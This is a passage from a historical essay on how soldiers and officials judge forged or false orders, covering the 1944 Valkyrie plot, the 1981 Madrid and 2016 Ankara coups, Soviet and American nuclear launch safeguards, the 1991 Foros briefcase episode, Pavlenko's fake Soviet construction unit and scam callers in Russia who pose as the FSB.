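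By the time Stauffenberg reached the Bendlerblock at about half past four and told Fromm that Hitler was dead, Fromm had already telephoned Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel in East Prussia, who told him Hitler had survived. Fromm refused to take part and the plotters arrested him. He had long known that a plot existed and had been waiting to see whether it would succeed, so he isn't a good example of an officer who saw through a forgery. But because of his call, the plotters lost the one man who could have given most of their orders legitimately.

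### Major Remer and Lieutenant Hagen

The most important unit in Berlin was the guard battalion under Major Otto Ernst Remer, a decorated front-line officer and a committed Nazi. The city commandant, General Paul von Hase, was one of the plotters and thought Remer would obey as long as he believed what he was told. At ten past four Hase summoned Remer to his headquarters. He told him that Hitler had met with an accident, that the army had taken over executive power, and that Remer must seal off the government quarter and let nobody through, not even generals or ministers.

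Remer's own superior gave him the order in person, so he could have verified both the sender and the channel. Only the reason given for the order was false. By half past six his companies had closed the streets.

Remer described the day in a report two days later. *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli* (Remer and Schlee, 1954) includes it alongside a report by his company commander. Remer says he was uneasy from the start. Nobody gave him a written order or named Hitler's successor. He told his officers to obey only him, and he sent Lieutenant Hans Hagen to find out what was going on.

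Hagen, a propaganda ministry official serving in the battalion, was there that afternoon to give a political lecture. By his own account in *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli* (Hagen, 1955), the wording of the order bothered him. It said that "the Wehrmacht", the armed forces, had taken over the government, and he thought such an anonymous phrase didn't fit a state built around one leader. He also believed he had seen a retired field marshal driving through Berlin in full uniform, though he later called the man the "supposed" field marshal. He asked Remer to release him from his orders and advised Remer to keep carrying out Hase's commands to avoid suspicion. Then he took a motorcycle to see Goebbels.

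Goebbels received Hagen at 5.25. Goebbels knew about the bomb but not about the coup, and exclaimed that it was impossible. Hagen pointed out of the window at a company of the battalion driving past in lorries.

Hagen went back to fetch Remer, but didn't dare enter Hase's office and sent a message instead. Remer said he asked Hase for permission to visit Goebbels, and Hase told him to stay where he was. Remer told his adjutant that his own head was now at stake, thought for a moment and went anyway. He arrived at 6.55. Hagen had threatened to have the SS storm the building after 6.57.

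Goebbels assured Remer that Hitler was unhurt and put him through to headquarters. Hitler asked Remer whether he recognised his voice, and Remer said yes. Hitler placed him under his direct command and told him to crush all resistance. At about seven o'clock the battalion changed sides.

If Remer's report is accurate, he did what the obedience argument predicts an officer would not do. He doubted an order and checked it, even though he feared what would happen if he did. But he wrote the report when a suspicion of disloyalty could have got him killed. In October 1944 Martin Bormann, the head of the party's chancellery, noted trial testimony that Remer had at first been inclined to obey everything and had gone to Goebbels only once Hase allowed it. The police replied that other evidence supported the main points of Remer's account, but that much of the credit belonged to Hagen. In both versions,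 Remer kept his men at their posts for about two hours while someone else did the checking.

Hagen was unusually well placed to do that because he had a civilian employer outside the army's chain of command, a minister he could reach within minutes, and a commanding officer who trusted him. He resembled a political officer who reports to the party by a separate route, so his success somewhat supports the claim that distrustful regimes are hard to fool, though it was partly luck, because he was in the barracks only for the lecture. Hagen still wrote that he was reporting himself for acting outside his orders, but the regime promoted him to captain.

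Berlin had the parallel forces used in coup-proofing to protect a leader from his army, but Heinemann finds that neither the SS reserve units, nor the Gestapo, nor the air force troops in the city did anything to support the regime that day. According to Hagen, the SS troops received an alert but stayed in their barracks. A major and a lieutenant who had both been taking orders from the plotters exposed the deception instead.

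Remer then had to convince others that his new orders were genuine. His adjutant approached a nearby armoured unit and learned that a colonel had just told its commander to assemble under General Heinz Guderian and had threatened to shoot anyone who disobeyed. When the adjutant explained that Hitler had personally put Remer in charge, the colonel answered that only Guderian could command the tanks. A major's claim to have just spoken to Hitler sounded like something a plotter would invent, and Remer didn't know which side the tank force was on until another officer visited it.

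### Paris, Vienna, Prague and the other districts

Outside Berlin, most commanders never had to judge the plotters' messages without other information. The district offices needed time to decode the messages, and Heinemann notes that the announcement of Hitler's death reached them together with radio reports that he was alive. The German Resistance Memorial Center adds that direct counter-orders from Hitler's headquarters also arrived then. Most commanders waited, and some telephoned East Prussia, where Keitel told them that Hitler had survived. Waiting was an easy way to check the plotters' claims, since it offended nobody and the radio reports soon gave the commanders a reason not to obey.

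The plotters did best in Paris, where the military governor, General Carl-Heinrich von Stülpnagel, was one of them. His troops arrested the SS and security police leadership and held them for several hours. The soldiers who made the arrests may have believed the story, but Stülpnagel was not deceived, so the arrests are little evidence of how easily the message deceived senior officers. Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, the commander in the west, had known of the conspiracy and might have joined it if Hitler had died. He had the news checked by telephone and refused to go on after General Helmuth Stieff, himself a plotter, confirmed that Hitler was alive.

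Vienna is a better test, because officers there who had no part in the plot carried out some of the orders. They invited leading party and SS men to their headquarters and detained them politely. When Keitel told them by phone that evening that Hitler was alive, they released their prisoners with apologies. Officers in Prague and Kassel also followed some of the orders before reversing course. Much like Malet's soldiers, these officers obeyed the genuine correction as readily as the forged message.

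According to Jander, Stauffenberg kept insisting by teleprinter until 9.05 p.m. that Hitler was dead. In the end his own colleagues resisted him. First Lieutenant Wolfram Röhrig, the head of the signals centre, had begun to delay the plotters' messages. At nine o'clock Lieutenant Colonel Franz Herber, one of Olbricht's staff officers, demanded to know what was happening, and Olbricht had no convincing answer. Herber and several others collected weapons. After a gunfight in the corridors at about half past ten, they overpowered the plotters and freed Fromm. Remer's first soldiers didn't reach the courtyard until shortly before midnight, although the building was ten minutes' walk from Goebbels's house.

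Heinemann thinks these officers may have been moved by ambition, the oath to Hitler, hurt pride at not being trusted, or fear of ending up on the wrong side. Fear would have made them ask questions rather than keep quiet. They could see that the regime would take revenge on everyone in the building, which in the earlier model is a sharp rise in the penalty for acting on a forgery. They had no such fear at four o'clock, when the orders still looked routine.

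Fromm immediately had Stauffenberg, Olbricht and two others shot. Hitler had already made Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, commander of the Reserve Army and declared that nobody was to carry out Fromm's orders. So Fromm had no valid authority to order the executions either, but a lieutenant and ten sergeants from the guard battalion obeyed him.

### "Orders = Obedience"

Jander concludes that the plotters relied too heavily on the formula "Orders = Obedience", and the evidence from the evening supports this. A signals officer held back messages, district commanders waited for better information, and a staff officer asked his general for an explanation, even though the army was famous for discipline and the regime was murderous.

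The plotters, though, knew that soldiers' obedience had limits. Stauffenberg had always said that a coup would be hopeless while Hitler was alive, and Heinemann and Hoffmann both think events proved him right. The message began with Hitler's death because the soldiers had sworn their oath to him personally and a dead man couldn't countermand it. It worked fairly well between about four and seven, while recipients in Berlin still thought Hitler might be dead. It stopped working when people heard that he was alive, news that reached them through radio stations the plotters had failed to take. The plotters' mistake was to keep sending orders after the assumption behind them no longer held.

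A habit of obeying therefore gave the forgers perhaps three hours in Berlin. Ending the deception relied on the same habit, because it required someone the officers were more accustomed to obeying.

### Madrid, 23 February 1981

Spain was a young democracy when Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led some 200 civil guards into the lower house of parliament at 6.23 p.m. and took the deputies and the government hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets and proclaimed that he was keeping order until he received instructions from the king.

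King Juan Carlos had given no one such a mission, but the plotters told officers that he backed them. They cited General Alfonso Armada as proof, which was plausible because he had run the king's household for years. That afternoon a major told the senior officers of the Brunete armoured division, the strongest force near Madrid, that Armada would be at the palace with the king. The division's commander, General José Juste, went along with the plan, and his units began preparing to move on the capital.

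Juste then telephoned the palace and asked for Armada. By the usual account, the king's secretary, Sabino Fernández Campo, told him that Armada was neither there nor expected. Juste replied that this changed things. He and his superior, General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, called back the units that had begun to leave.

Juste asked for a colleague whom he had reason to expect at the palace. The question gave no offence, and a truthful answer was enough to disprove the story. Asking whether the king supported a coup would have been dangerous if the answer was yes and embarrassing if it was no. An officer in a frightened army might disguise a check in the same way, although Juste served a constitutional monarch.

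The king and his staff spent the evening telephoning the regional commanders to tell them that he opposed the coup. Soldiers had occupied the state broadcaster for over an hour, which delayed his televised statement until about 1:15 a.m., when he appeared in uniform. Milans withdrew his tanks before dawn. Tejero held out until midday, and the major who had briefed the Brunete division joined him in parliament with about a hundred men soon after the king's broadcast. A call from the king could stop officers who had believed he was behind the coup, but it had much less effect on the men who had made up or embraced that story for their own ends.

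Quintana Lacaci reportedly said afterwards that he would have obeyed just as promptly if the king had ordered him to storm parliament. If so, Spain's democracy survived that night because the supreme commander wanted it to, and the legality of the orders had little influence on a general who could have ended it. Most of his generation of officers had made their careers under the dictator Francisco Franco, who had chosen Juan Carlos as his successor, so their behaviour shows more about that army than about democracies in general. Some writers have suspected that the king hesitated or knew more than he admitted. Even if they are right, the officers who called the palace learned that they had no order from him.

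### Ankara, 15 July 2016

In Turkey the plotters made it impossible to call the supposed sender. They seized the chief of the General Staff, General Hulusi Akar, at his headquarters in Ankara and flew him to an air base. They sent a directive over the General Staff's own message system, declaring martial law and naming officers to take over the provinces. It looked like an order from the top of the army. By his own account, Akar refused to put his name to the coup, even with a gun at his head.

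Members of Akar's personal staff had joined the plot and might have falsely reassured an officer who rang his office. But the directive was signed by a brigadier general from the personnel branch, who had no authority to place the country under military rule. The constitution gave that power to the cabinet, under the president, and required parliament's approval. An officer could therefore have rejected the directive as unauthorised or illegal without reaching Akar.

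Commanders learned mostly from other people that it lacked his approval. At about eleven, Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım told a television channel by telephone that a group within the army was acting outside the chain of command. General Ümit Dündar, who led the First Army in Istanbul, publicly said the same, and the government later made him acting chief of staff. At about half past midnight, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke to the country by video call on a mobile phone that a news presenter held up to the studio camera. The plotters had taken the state broadcaster and made an announcer read their statement, but they hadn't silenced the private channels.

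It is harder to establish what persuaded each commander in Ankara than in Berlin, because the huge purge that followed gave every officer a strong reason to say he had recognised the fraud immediately. Many soldiers on the streets said their officers had told them they were on an exercise or responding to terrorism, a cover story much like Valkyrie's. The government regained control partly by telephone and partly because police, loyal troops and crowds of civilians resisted the plotters. About 250 people died opposing the coup.

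One call that night shows how much a soldier could rely on a familiar voice. General Zekai Aksakallı, the head of the special forces, learned that a rebel brigadier, Semih Terzi, was on his way to take over their headquarters. He telephoned Ömer Halisdemir, a sergeant major there who knew him well, told him that Terzi was a traitor and ordered him to kill Terzi. Halisdemir did so, and Terzi's men shot him dead. The order was genuine and probably saved the headquarters. But Halisdemir had little evidence that it was genuine beyond the voice and his trust in Aksakallı, and a plotter who could imitate Aksakallı might have used the same trust against a loyal general.

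### Dictatorship and democracy

Officers in Hitler's Germany, democratic Spain and Turkey under an elected but increasingly authoritarian government followed false orders until someone with a better claim to their obedience contradicted them. Hitler and Juan Carlos did this themselves or through their staff. Akar couldn't, but the president and prime minister outranked him and could still speak for the state. Regime type seems to have mattered less than whether the plotters had left someone with that authority free to speak.

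This pattern comes from three failed coups, so it doesn't show that reaching the ruler usually works. Plotters who capture the ruler and the broadcaster at the start are more likely to win, and if they do, nobody remembers their first orders as forgeries. The recipients in these three cases needed information from another source to stop being fooled, as did the officers who caught Malet, but they didn't need to become more democratic or less obedient.

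### If Hitler had been dead, cut off or imitated

We can only infer what would have happened without a living ruler to call. If the bomb had killed Hitler, Keitel would have had to confirm the first line of the plotters' message to everyone who called. Jander expects that soldiers would then have felt free of their oath and that several undecided generals would have joined. Fromm might well have been one of them, and the orders in his name would then really have come from him. The plotters feared that Himmler or Hermann Göring, the air force chief, might carry on the regime, so officers would probably have received two sets of orders, with no single person able to settle which was valid. A commander might then have followed whichever side reached him first or had more troops nearby.

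The plotters tried to make Hitler unreachable. The German Resistance Memorial Center's *Erich Fellgiebel* records that Fellgiebel, the signals chief, tried to cut off all communications with the Wolf's Lair. Hoffmann says he succeeded in blocking the lines, but the block can't have lasted long or been complete, since Fromm got through to Keitel that afternoon. If it had held until morning, Goebbels could have told Remer only what he himself believed, and Remer would have had to choose between a minister and his own general. Vienna's officers would probably have kept their prisoners overnight. A long silence might have made some commanders suspicious, but it would also have fitted the story that Hitler was dead. The men who isolated Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 relied on the same advantage.

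A convincing imitation would have been more dangerous still. Remer relied on recognising Hitler's voice, which was a reasonable test in 1944, when few people could have mimicked Hitler well enough to fool an officer he had decorated. It is a poor test now that software can copy voices. Even in 1944, Remer was vulnerable because Goebbels had placed the call, from his own house, and Remer asked Hitler nothing that only Hitler could have answered. If Goebbels had been the plotter and had found a good enough mimic, Remer would probably have turned his battalion against a loyal general. Juste in Madrid was better protected, although he didn't speak to the king, because he telephoned the palace himself and asked about something the plotters had told him. An impostor would have had to be on the palace switchboard and know why Juste was asking for Armada.

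## Do distrustful regimes build better safeguards? Soviet and American nuclear launch control

When Hitler told Major Remer to crush the 1944 coup, Remer had only the voice to judge the order by. During the Cold War, Soviet and American missile officers could compare codes and needed their colleagues to agree. The one-party Soviet state and the democratic United States both needed genuine launch orders to work and false ones to fail. After the Cold War, people who had run or studied both systems described them in public, so nuclear command is the best-documented test of whether distrust produces better safeguards.

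The documentation is still patchy. Podvig (2025) warns in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that documents on Soviet accidents hardly exist, and that most of what historians know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Britain kept its arrangements entirely secret until December 2008, according to the Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom*.

### Custodians and the preliminary command

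For about the first decade, the Soviet armed forces held no nuclear weapons. The industry that built the weapons stored them in pieces, and would have assembled and released them only after a decision by political and military leaders. In 1958 a special directorate of the defence ministry took over and kept the warheads in its own stores, apart from the missiles and bombers. A forger who fooled a missile commander would therefore still have had to fool the custodians to get a warhead. Naval weapons were an exception, because crews took charge of them once they were on board.

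Distrust was one reason for this arrangement, and another was that the first bombs were so complicated that only specialists could assemble them. The separation ended for many missiles in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union began putting them in silos, ready to fire. The custodians then installed the warheads and handed the armed missiles over to the crews.

The designers of a new command system studied how many people should take part in a launch decision. According to Podvig, they aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. If that means an asteroid a kilometre wide, the target was roughly one launch in half a million years. Podvig learned of this target from an interview in 2002, and it doesn't show what the designers achieved. The chance that three powerful men will conspire is also much harder to estimate than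 the chance that a switch will fail.

In peacetime, the system physically could not carry out a launch order, even a perfectly forged one. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which connected the links needed to transmit a launch order.

Several leaders shared the authority to send the preliminary command. They would have discussed it in a conference call that probably had to include the Communist Party's general secretary (later the president), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, the military's central headquarters. Each had a portable terminal called a Cheget, the Soviet "nuclear briefcase". According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, the system also accepted a launch order only after a signal that an enemy attack had begun. To strike first, the leader and the defence minister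 would both have had to order the central command post to create that signal by hand, so the leader couldn't start a nuclear war alone.

Missile crews were also a check. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Consolidating the Nuclear Arsenal* says that a launch from a land-based control centre needed at least three people, any of whom could in effect veto it. The crews didn't have the codes that unlocked their missiles, and the system automatically alerted a command post near Moscow to unauthorised attempts.

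In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent the command centres of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one of about thirty centres obeyed. Officers at the others recognised the order as a mistake, although it had come through the genuine channel.

This counts against the claim that authoritarian officers obey whatever order they receive. Nearly all of these men held back, even though they served a regime that demanded obedience. Podvig notes that Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, so an alert in quiet times would have looked odd. They also knew that their equipment was unreliable. A forger who sent the same order during a real crisis might have done much better, and one who needed only a single division to obey would have succeeded even that day.

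### The United States and Britain

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this rule to a National Security Council policy of 1948. Senior officers may advise the president, but they must then transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the system as built for speed and says past reforms aimed to stop rogue commanders and mistakes, not an unwise president.

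Sole authority makes a genuine order easier to send, since nobody has to locate the defence minister during a missile attack. But shared authority protects better against an impostor, who would have to imitate or deceive several people who know each other and can compare what they have heard.

American commanders often resisted coded locks, called permissive action links, because they feared that a missing code would stop a genuine launch. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons in Europe, but other weapons got them later or not at all. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became an expert on nuclear command, later wrote that the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

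American submarines had no such locks when the Soviet Union collapsed. SIPRI says their crews already held the codes that enabled the missiles. They needed only an authorisation code from above, though several crew members had to act together.

Britain's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, told the defence secretary in 1966 that ministers needed "ironclad" control over any nuclear weapons they deployed. The Royal Navy objected that this would insult its senior officers by suggesting they might defy orders, and it prevailed. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) describes a BBC finding that a British submarine commander could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister's office. AFP says the United States, Russia and France all required a code from the head of government by then. The UK Defence Journal reports that British missiles still have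 no coded locks and depend on the naval chain of command. Only the prime minister may order a strike, but when Keir Starmer visited a submarine in March 2025, the captain showed him the launch key kept on board, according to The Japan Times (2025).

The Navy's argument concerned disloyal officers, but a loyal captain might still fire if he believed a false message from the prime minister. Britain has a reason beyond pride for going without locks. Its submarines must be able to strike back after an attack has destroyed London, and a code might be lost with the government.

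### Blair's comparison

In September 1991, Blair and Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet expert who had worked with nuclear systems for thirty years, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup*, Blair called Soviet safeguards "much more stringent" than those of America or any other nuclear state. Pavlov said that, except in retaliation, a launch needed authorisation from three leaders and approval from the heads of the services operating the weapons. All Soviet long-range weapons, including those on submarines, had coded locks. Soviet missiles also carried explosive charges that could destroy them in flight after an accidental launch, while American missiles carried such charges only on tests.

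Blair's judgement strongly supports the second claim, that distrust protects autocracies. He knew the American system from the inside and was studying both systems with Pavlov. He also linked the Soviet safeguards to politics. In *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, a paper for an American commission in the late 1990s, he described tight central control as a core value of Russian political and military culture.

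Strategy may explain part of the difference, however. Podvig argues that Soviet planners mainly intended to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on their territory, which left time for leaders to confer. The 2001 chapter describes launching on warning, before the enemy's missiles landed, as the main option. If the chapter is right, Soviet leaders accepted extra checks even though they would have had only minutes to decide.

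China offers some support for the idea that a frightened ruler tightens control. In 1969 Lin Biao, Mao Zedong's chosen successor, raised the army's readiness without authorisation, and Mao reportedly saw this as an attempt to take control of the nuclear weapons. In the book that contains Sokov's *Controlling Soviet/Russian Nuclear Weapons in Times of Instability*, Peter Feaver summarises research by Mark Stokes, who argues that memories of this period led China to centralise its warheads and keep their custodians separate from the units that would fire them. In Stokes's account, these controls came from a scare about a particular rival and years of turmoil, not from one-party rule alone.

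Pavlov also warned the senators that the Soviet Union's 15,000 or so tactical weapons, built for the battlefield, had fewer locks than its long-range missiles and were easier to carry away. SIPRI cites a Russian source who said some old tactical warheads had unreliable mechanical locks or none at all. Separate storage made up for some of this weakness, but even this very distrustful state protected nearly half its arsenal less well than the rest.

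### The president's terminal

The most serious test of the Soviet system came on 18 August 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, was on holiday at Foros in Crimea when a group including the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the head of the KGB, the secret police, tried to take power. In *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (2004), Mikhail Tsypkin translates what the officers responsible for Gorbachev's Cheget later told prosecutors.

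Three officers were on duty with the terminal in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from Gorbachev's house. They were supposed to carry out only the president's orders, but the KGB controlled the gate and the telephones. At 4.32 p.m. all their lines went dead except a radio telephone to a nearby exchange. The watch commander, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, called the exchange and asked for Moscow, but the operator said it couldn't reach anybody.

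A few minutes later a KGB general took Kirillov to Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the Soviet ground forces and one of the plotters. Varennikov told him that the terminal's communications were meant to be off for 24 hours and that the president knew all about it. Some plotters later claimed that Gorbachev had approved, but he was their prisoner. Like a forger, Varennikov was using the president's authority for something the president hadn't ordered.

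Kirillov tried to restore contact with Moscow, questioned the guards several times and asked the head of the KGB's bodyguard service what was happening. The man told him it was none of his business and to keep working. Kirillov then tried the direct line to Gorbachev, which was dead too. When he asked to speak to his own commander, Colonel Vasil'ev, a KGB general refused.

In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the General Staff division that looked after the system, learned soon after five that contact with the president's terminal had failed. According to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, he asked someone to look into it and went home as usual. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide near Foros had damaged the cable. Boldyrev had just heard on the radio that an emergency committee had taken power, and he realized the rock slide story was false. He tried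 to call his officers, but the government exchange in Yalta refused to connect him.

When Vasil'ev arrived at the gate that morning to change the watch, a KGB border guard told him his pass was no longer valid. The guard lent Vasil'ev's group a radio, on which they heard that Gorbachev was too ill to govern. They knew he was healthy, because nobody had cancelled his flight to Moscow that day. They waited more than an hour for a decision, then went back to their lodgings.

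Boldyrev's superior then ordered him to bring the terminal and its officers to Moscow. Boldyrev replied that he couldn't reach them. His superior made a call, the KGB gave permission, and the telephones started working again. By two in the afternoon the duty officers had left the president's compound with the terminal. They erased its memory and flew to Moscow that evening in Gorbachev's plane.

Tsypkin attributes this to "habitual humility" after decades of nearly superstitious fear of the KGB. The episode is closer to the evidence needed for the first claim than anything in Paris or Berlin. Vasil'ev had good reason to disbelieve the official story but turned back. Boldyrev guessed the truth but passed on the order to remove the terminal and, as far as his testimony shows, raised no alarm.

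But none of the testimony that Tsypkin translates mentions fear, and Kirillov asked questions at least five times, which suggests he wasn't afraid to. His obstacle was the KGB, which controlled every way he could get an answer, including the hundred metres to the president's door. A democracy's officer might not have got any further if armed guards had surrounded him and cut his lines. Habitual deference explains Boldyrev's conduct better than Kirillov's, since Boldyrev was in Moscow with a whole headquarters around him. Even so, his own superior gave the order to fetch the terminal, and much of the army's leadership appeared to support the new committee.

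### Who could have launched?

In Tsypkin's account, taking the president's terminal didn't give the plotters the means to launch nuclear weapons. Operators in Moscow switched off the other two terminals, which belonged to Yazov and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev. There is no evidence that Gennady Yanaev, the vice-president whom the plotters had put in Gorbachev's place, received a terminal. The heads of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force also reportedly agreed to block any launch order from the plotters.

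Blair also told the senators about this agreement. Tsypkin relies heavily on Blair's work, so the two accounts probably aren't independent. Blair found it "unsettling" that so much had depended on what a few commanders thought of the coup. Three men serving an authoritarian state were prepared to disobey, and their motives may have been mixed. Tsypkin suggests that senior officers doubted the coup would succeed and feared revenge from Gorbachev or from Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance. As in Berlin in 1944, fear could make officers less obedient when they weren't sure who would win.

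A few weeks after the coup, Kramer (1991) argued in *Warheads and Soviet Chaos* that removing Gorbachev's codes had made a launch harder, because the procedure required several people to act in an exact sequence. Boldyrev likewise told prosecutors that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole system.

Sokov believes the opposite. In his account, the system treated a long silence from the president as a sign that he might be dead, and passed his powers to the other two terminals. He thinks the plotters used one of these terminals on the morning of 19 August to raise the alert level of nuclear forces, bypassing the service chiefs. A submarine commander recalled that all the Northern Fleet's missile submarines went on alert. An air force navigator described custodians loading nuclear weapons onto his regiment's aircraft near Khabarovsk, for the first time he could remember.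 The head of the air force, who openly opposed the coup, couldn't stop the loading.

If Sokov is right, defeating the safeguards took only three people: the head of the KGB to isolate the president, and the defence minister and chief of the General Staff to use the powers that then passed to them. But his evidence for the alert is thin. It rests largely on two men's memories, and a higher alert doesn't prove that anyone used a terminal, because Yazov had also put troops on alert with an ordinary coded directive. Moiseyev's role is also uncertain. The Los Angeles Times first named him as a supporter of the coup in *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991), then printed a correction saying that nobody had established this. Sokov says it is unclear whether the plotters could have ordered a launch without signs of an enemy attack.

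Nobody launched a nuclear weapon, but Kramer saw no hint that any of the plotters had even considered it, so the technical barriers may never have been tested.

Other evidence suggests that the generals never needed the president's codes. Valentin Stepankov, the Russian prosecutor who investigated the coup, concluded that the top generals and the KGB had controlled the nuclear forces all along. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes while Gorbachev was cut off, making all three briefcases useless. If a general could do that on his own initiative, the president could use the briefcase to authorize a launch but could not block one by refusing. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) wrote that both the Russian and the American military held all the codes they needed for an all-out attack, whatever the public believed about presidential codes.

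The Soviet locks stopped a missile crew from firing on a forged order, because the crew lacked the codes, but they didn't stop the people who held the codes. A forger would have had to deceive the General Staff, where far fewer people could make the mistake and they had better means of checking. The locks therefore improved protection against outsiders, but not against a defence minister or a KGB chief.

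Centralisation made a false order from below harder to carry out, but it also removed some of the people who might have refused a false order from the top. Blair told the Los Angeles Times that in the early 1980s Soviet engineers built a system that let the top leadership fire many of the newest missiles by remote command, without their crews.

The safeguards also needed money. Blair reported that by the late 1990s, technical protections were failing for lack of maintenance and the CIA had warned that some Russian submarine crews might be able to launch on their own.

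After the coup, Gorbachev and Yeltsin left the nuclear system much as it was but, like Napoleon after Malet, closed the gap the plotters had used. They broke up the KGB and put the leaders' bodyguards and the government's telephones under separate agencies, so that no single official could again lock the president in and cut him off.

### Missiles and tanks

During the same three days, the plotters also needed ordinary troops, and no locks restricted their use. Launching missiles required agreement among several leaders, but Yazov's order as minister was enough to send tanks into Moscow. The Moscow Times describes crews who had no ammunition for their guns and did not want to fight anyone. When a crowd stopped one column near the Russian parliament, the soldiers did nothing. Yeltsin's supporters then persuaded Major Sergei Yevdokimov, whose men were guarding a bridge, to move six tanks to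 the parliament's side.

A suspicious ruler can accept elaborate checks on nuclear weapons because he almost never expects to use them, so the checks rarely delay anything. Police and soldiers, by contrast, receive orders every hour, and a police state could not function if three leaders had to approve each arrest. The weaker locks on Soviet tactical weapons fit this pattern, since there were thousands of these weapons and the army might have needed them quickly on a battlefield.

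The Soviet case therefore supports the second claim most strongly for a few very dangerous weapons. Saddam Hussein's rules for the Republican Guard show that a ruler can also require strict approval for large troop movements, though this hurt him in war. But locks on a country's missiles are hardly evidence that it has safeguards against a forged telephone order telling a policeman to release a prisoner or search a house.

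## Does fear of the secret police help impostors? Stalin's Soviet Union, and Russia and Ukraine since 2022

From 1948 to 1952, Nikolai Pavlenko ran a fake military construction unit in Stalin's Soviet Union, with branches across the country, bank accounts and armed guards. The secret police were hunting for enemies everywhere, and the Communist Party told officials to be vigilant too. If living among informers made people check strangers carefully, someone should have caught him within weeks.

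### Pavlenko's military unit

Khlevniuk (2019), in *The Pavlenko Construction Enterprise*, draws on newly opened archives and calls the unit the largest illegal private business known from Stalin's time. Pavlenko had already forged the papers for an earlier unit in 1942. After the war he obtained false documents that identified him as a major and an engineer. He then used a fake seal and stamp to found "Military Construction Administration No. 1", which he passed off as part of the defence ministry.

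Pavlenko's first road contract came from a coal-mining trust in Lvov. According to a summary of Khlevniuk's research by IQ.HSE, a website of Moscow's Higher School of Economics, the unit eventually had branches in 32 towns and cities and 64 government contracts worth 38 million rubles. It employed hundreds of people, including up to 35 armed guards. In 1952 a dissatisfied employee sent a complaint to Moscow, and the resulting inquiry found that the unit did not belong to any ministry. Sixteen of Pavlenko's associates received sentences of between five and 25 years, and a firing squad shot Pavlenko in 1955.

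Pavlenko owed much of his success to the military label. Banks, suppliers and customers treated a defence unit well, and military discipline made leaks less likely. He kept his employees' passports, which made it hard for them to leave, and only a small circle knew the truth. Heinzen (2025), in *Conspiracies Large and Small*, describes him as exploiting the state's secrecy rules. An official who asked too many questions about a military unit might have seemed to be prying into a secret.

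Pavlenko also bribed bank managers, local police chiefs and party secretaries with money and even cars. Khlevniuk explains that managers of real enterprises paid bribes too, because a signed and paid contract didn't guarantee delivery in the Soviet economy. Pavlenko did it for the same reason, not to hide that his unit was fake. Most of the officials who took his gifts probably didn't know they were protecting a fake unit, but accepting the gifts gave police chiefs a reason not to investigate him.

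Khlevniuk argues that many economic crimes went unpunished because the state concentrated on fabricating political and espionage cases. Repression and war had also led many people to buy false papers to hide their pasts, so a forged biography was not unusual. A country can therefore have a large secret police and still check identities poorly if officers spend their time fabricating cases.

Officials seem not to have wondered about Pavlenko, and neither account shows any who suspected him but were too frightened to ask. Orav (2024), in *Играя в прятки с Левиафаном*, a review of Khlevniuk's later book on the case, writes that no official asked where Pavlenko had come from, or even asked him or his representatives for documents. One of Pavlenko's men dealt with officials constantly and never had to show a party card. Personal trust replaced checking because it saved busy managers time. Orav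 strongly favours free markets and treats the affair as a lesson in the failure of socialism, but the point about documents doesn't depend on that view.

The case is only partly relevant to forged orders, because Pavlenko had forged an organisation and wanted money. His customers got the roads they paid for, on time and within budget. A mine director who wrote to the ministry to check would have gained nothing and lost a good contractor. An officer who receives a forged order to arrest a minister has far more to lose by believing it.

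Inside the unit, though, guards and workers took orders for years from a false major who claimed the authority of a ministry that had given him none. The prosecutor general saw the danger. According to Orav, his report to Stalin included a photograph of Pavlenko's men in uniform and pointed out that they had firearms. Some of them worked in the Smolensk and Tula regions, not very far from Moscow. The guards had agreed to protect a building site for Pavlenko. Marching for him would have been a much bigger step, and nobody knows whether they would have done it if he had asked.

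His exposure gives the rival view a little support, because a Soviet employee could bypass local officials and complain to Moscow, and Moscow investigated. But ordinary employees didn't know that the unit was fake, so the complaint was probably about something else, and it came after more than four years. Asking the defence ministry in 1948 would have revealed that the unit was fake.

### Callers who claim to be the FSB

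Since 2022, impostors in Russia have used the name of the secret police, unlike Pavlenko, who used the army's. They phone or message ordinary people, posing as police, investigators or officers of the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, and persuade some of them to set fire to army recruitment offices, banks and police cars. Usually they first take the victim's savings, then offer a chance to recover the money and help the state catch the thieves or traitors responsible.

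Mediazona's *The police are already looking for you. I’m a scammer* (2025), an investigation by an independent Russian news outlet, counted these attacks alongside those by opponents of the war:

| Year | Attacks organised by callers | Anti-war attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 71 |
| 2023 | 89 | 21 |
| 2024 | 92 | 1 |

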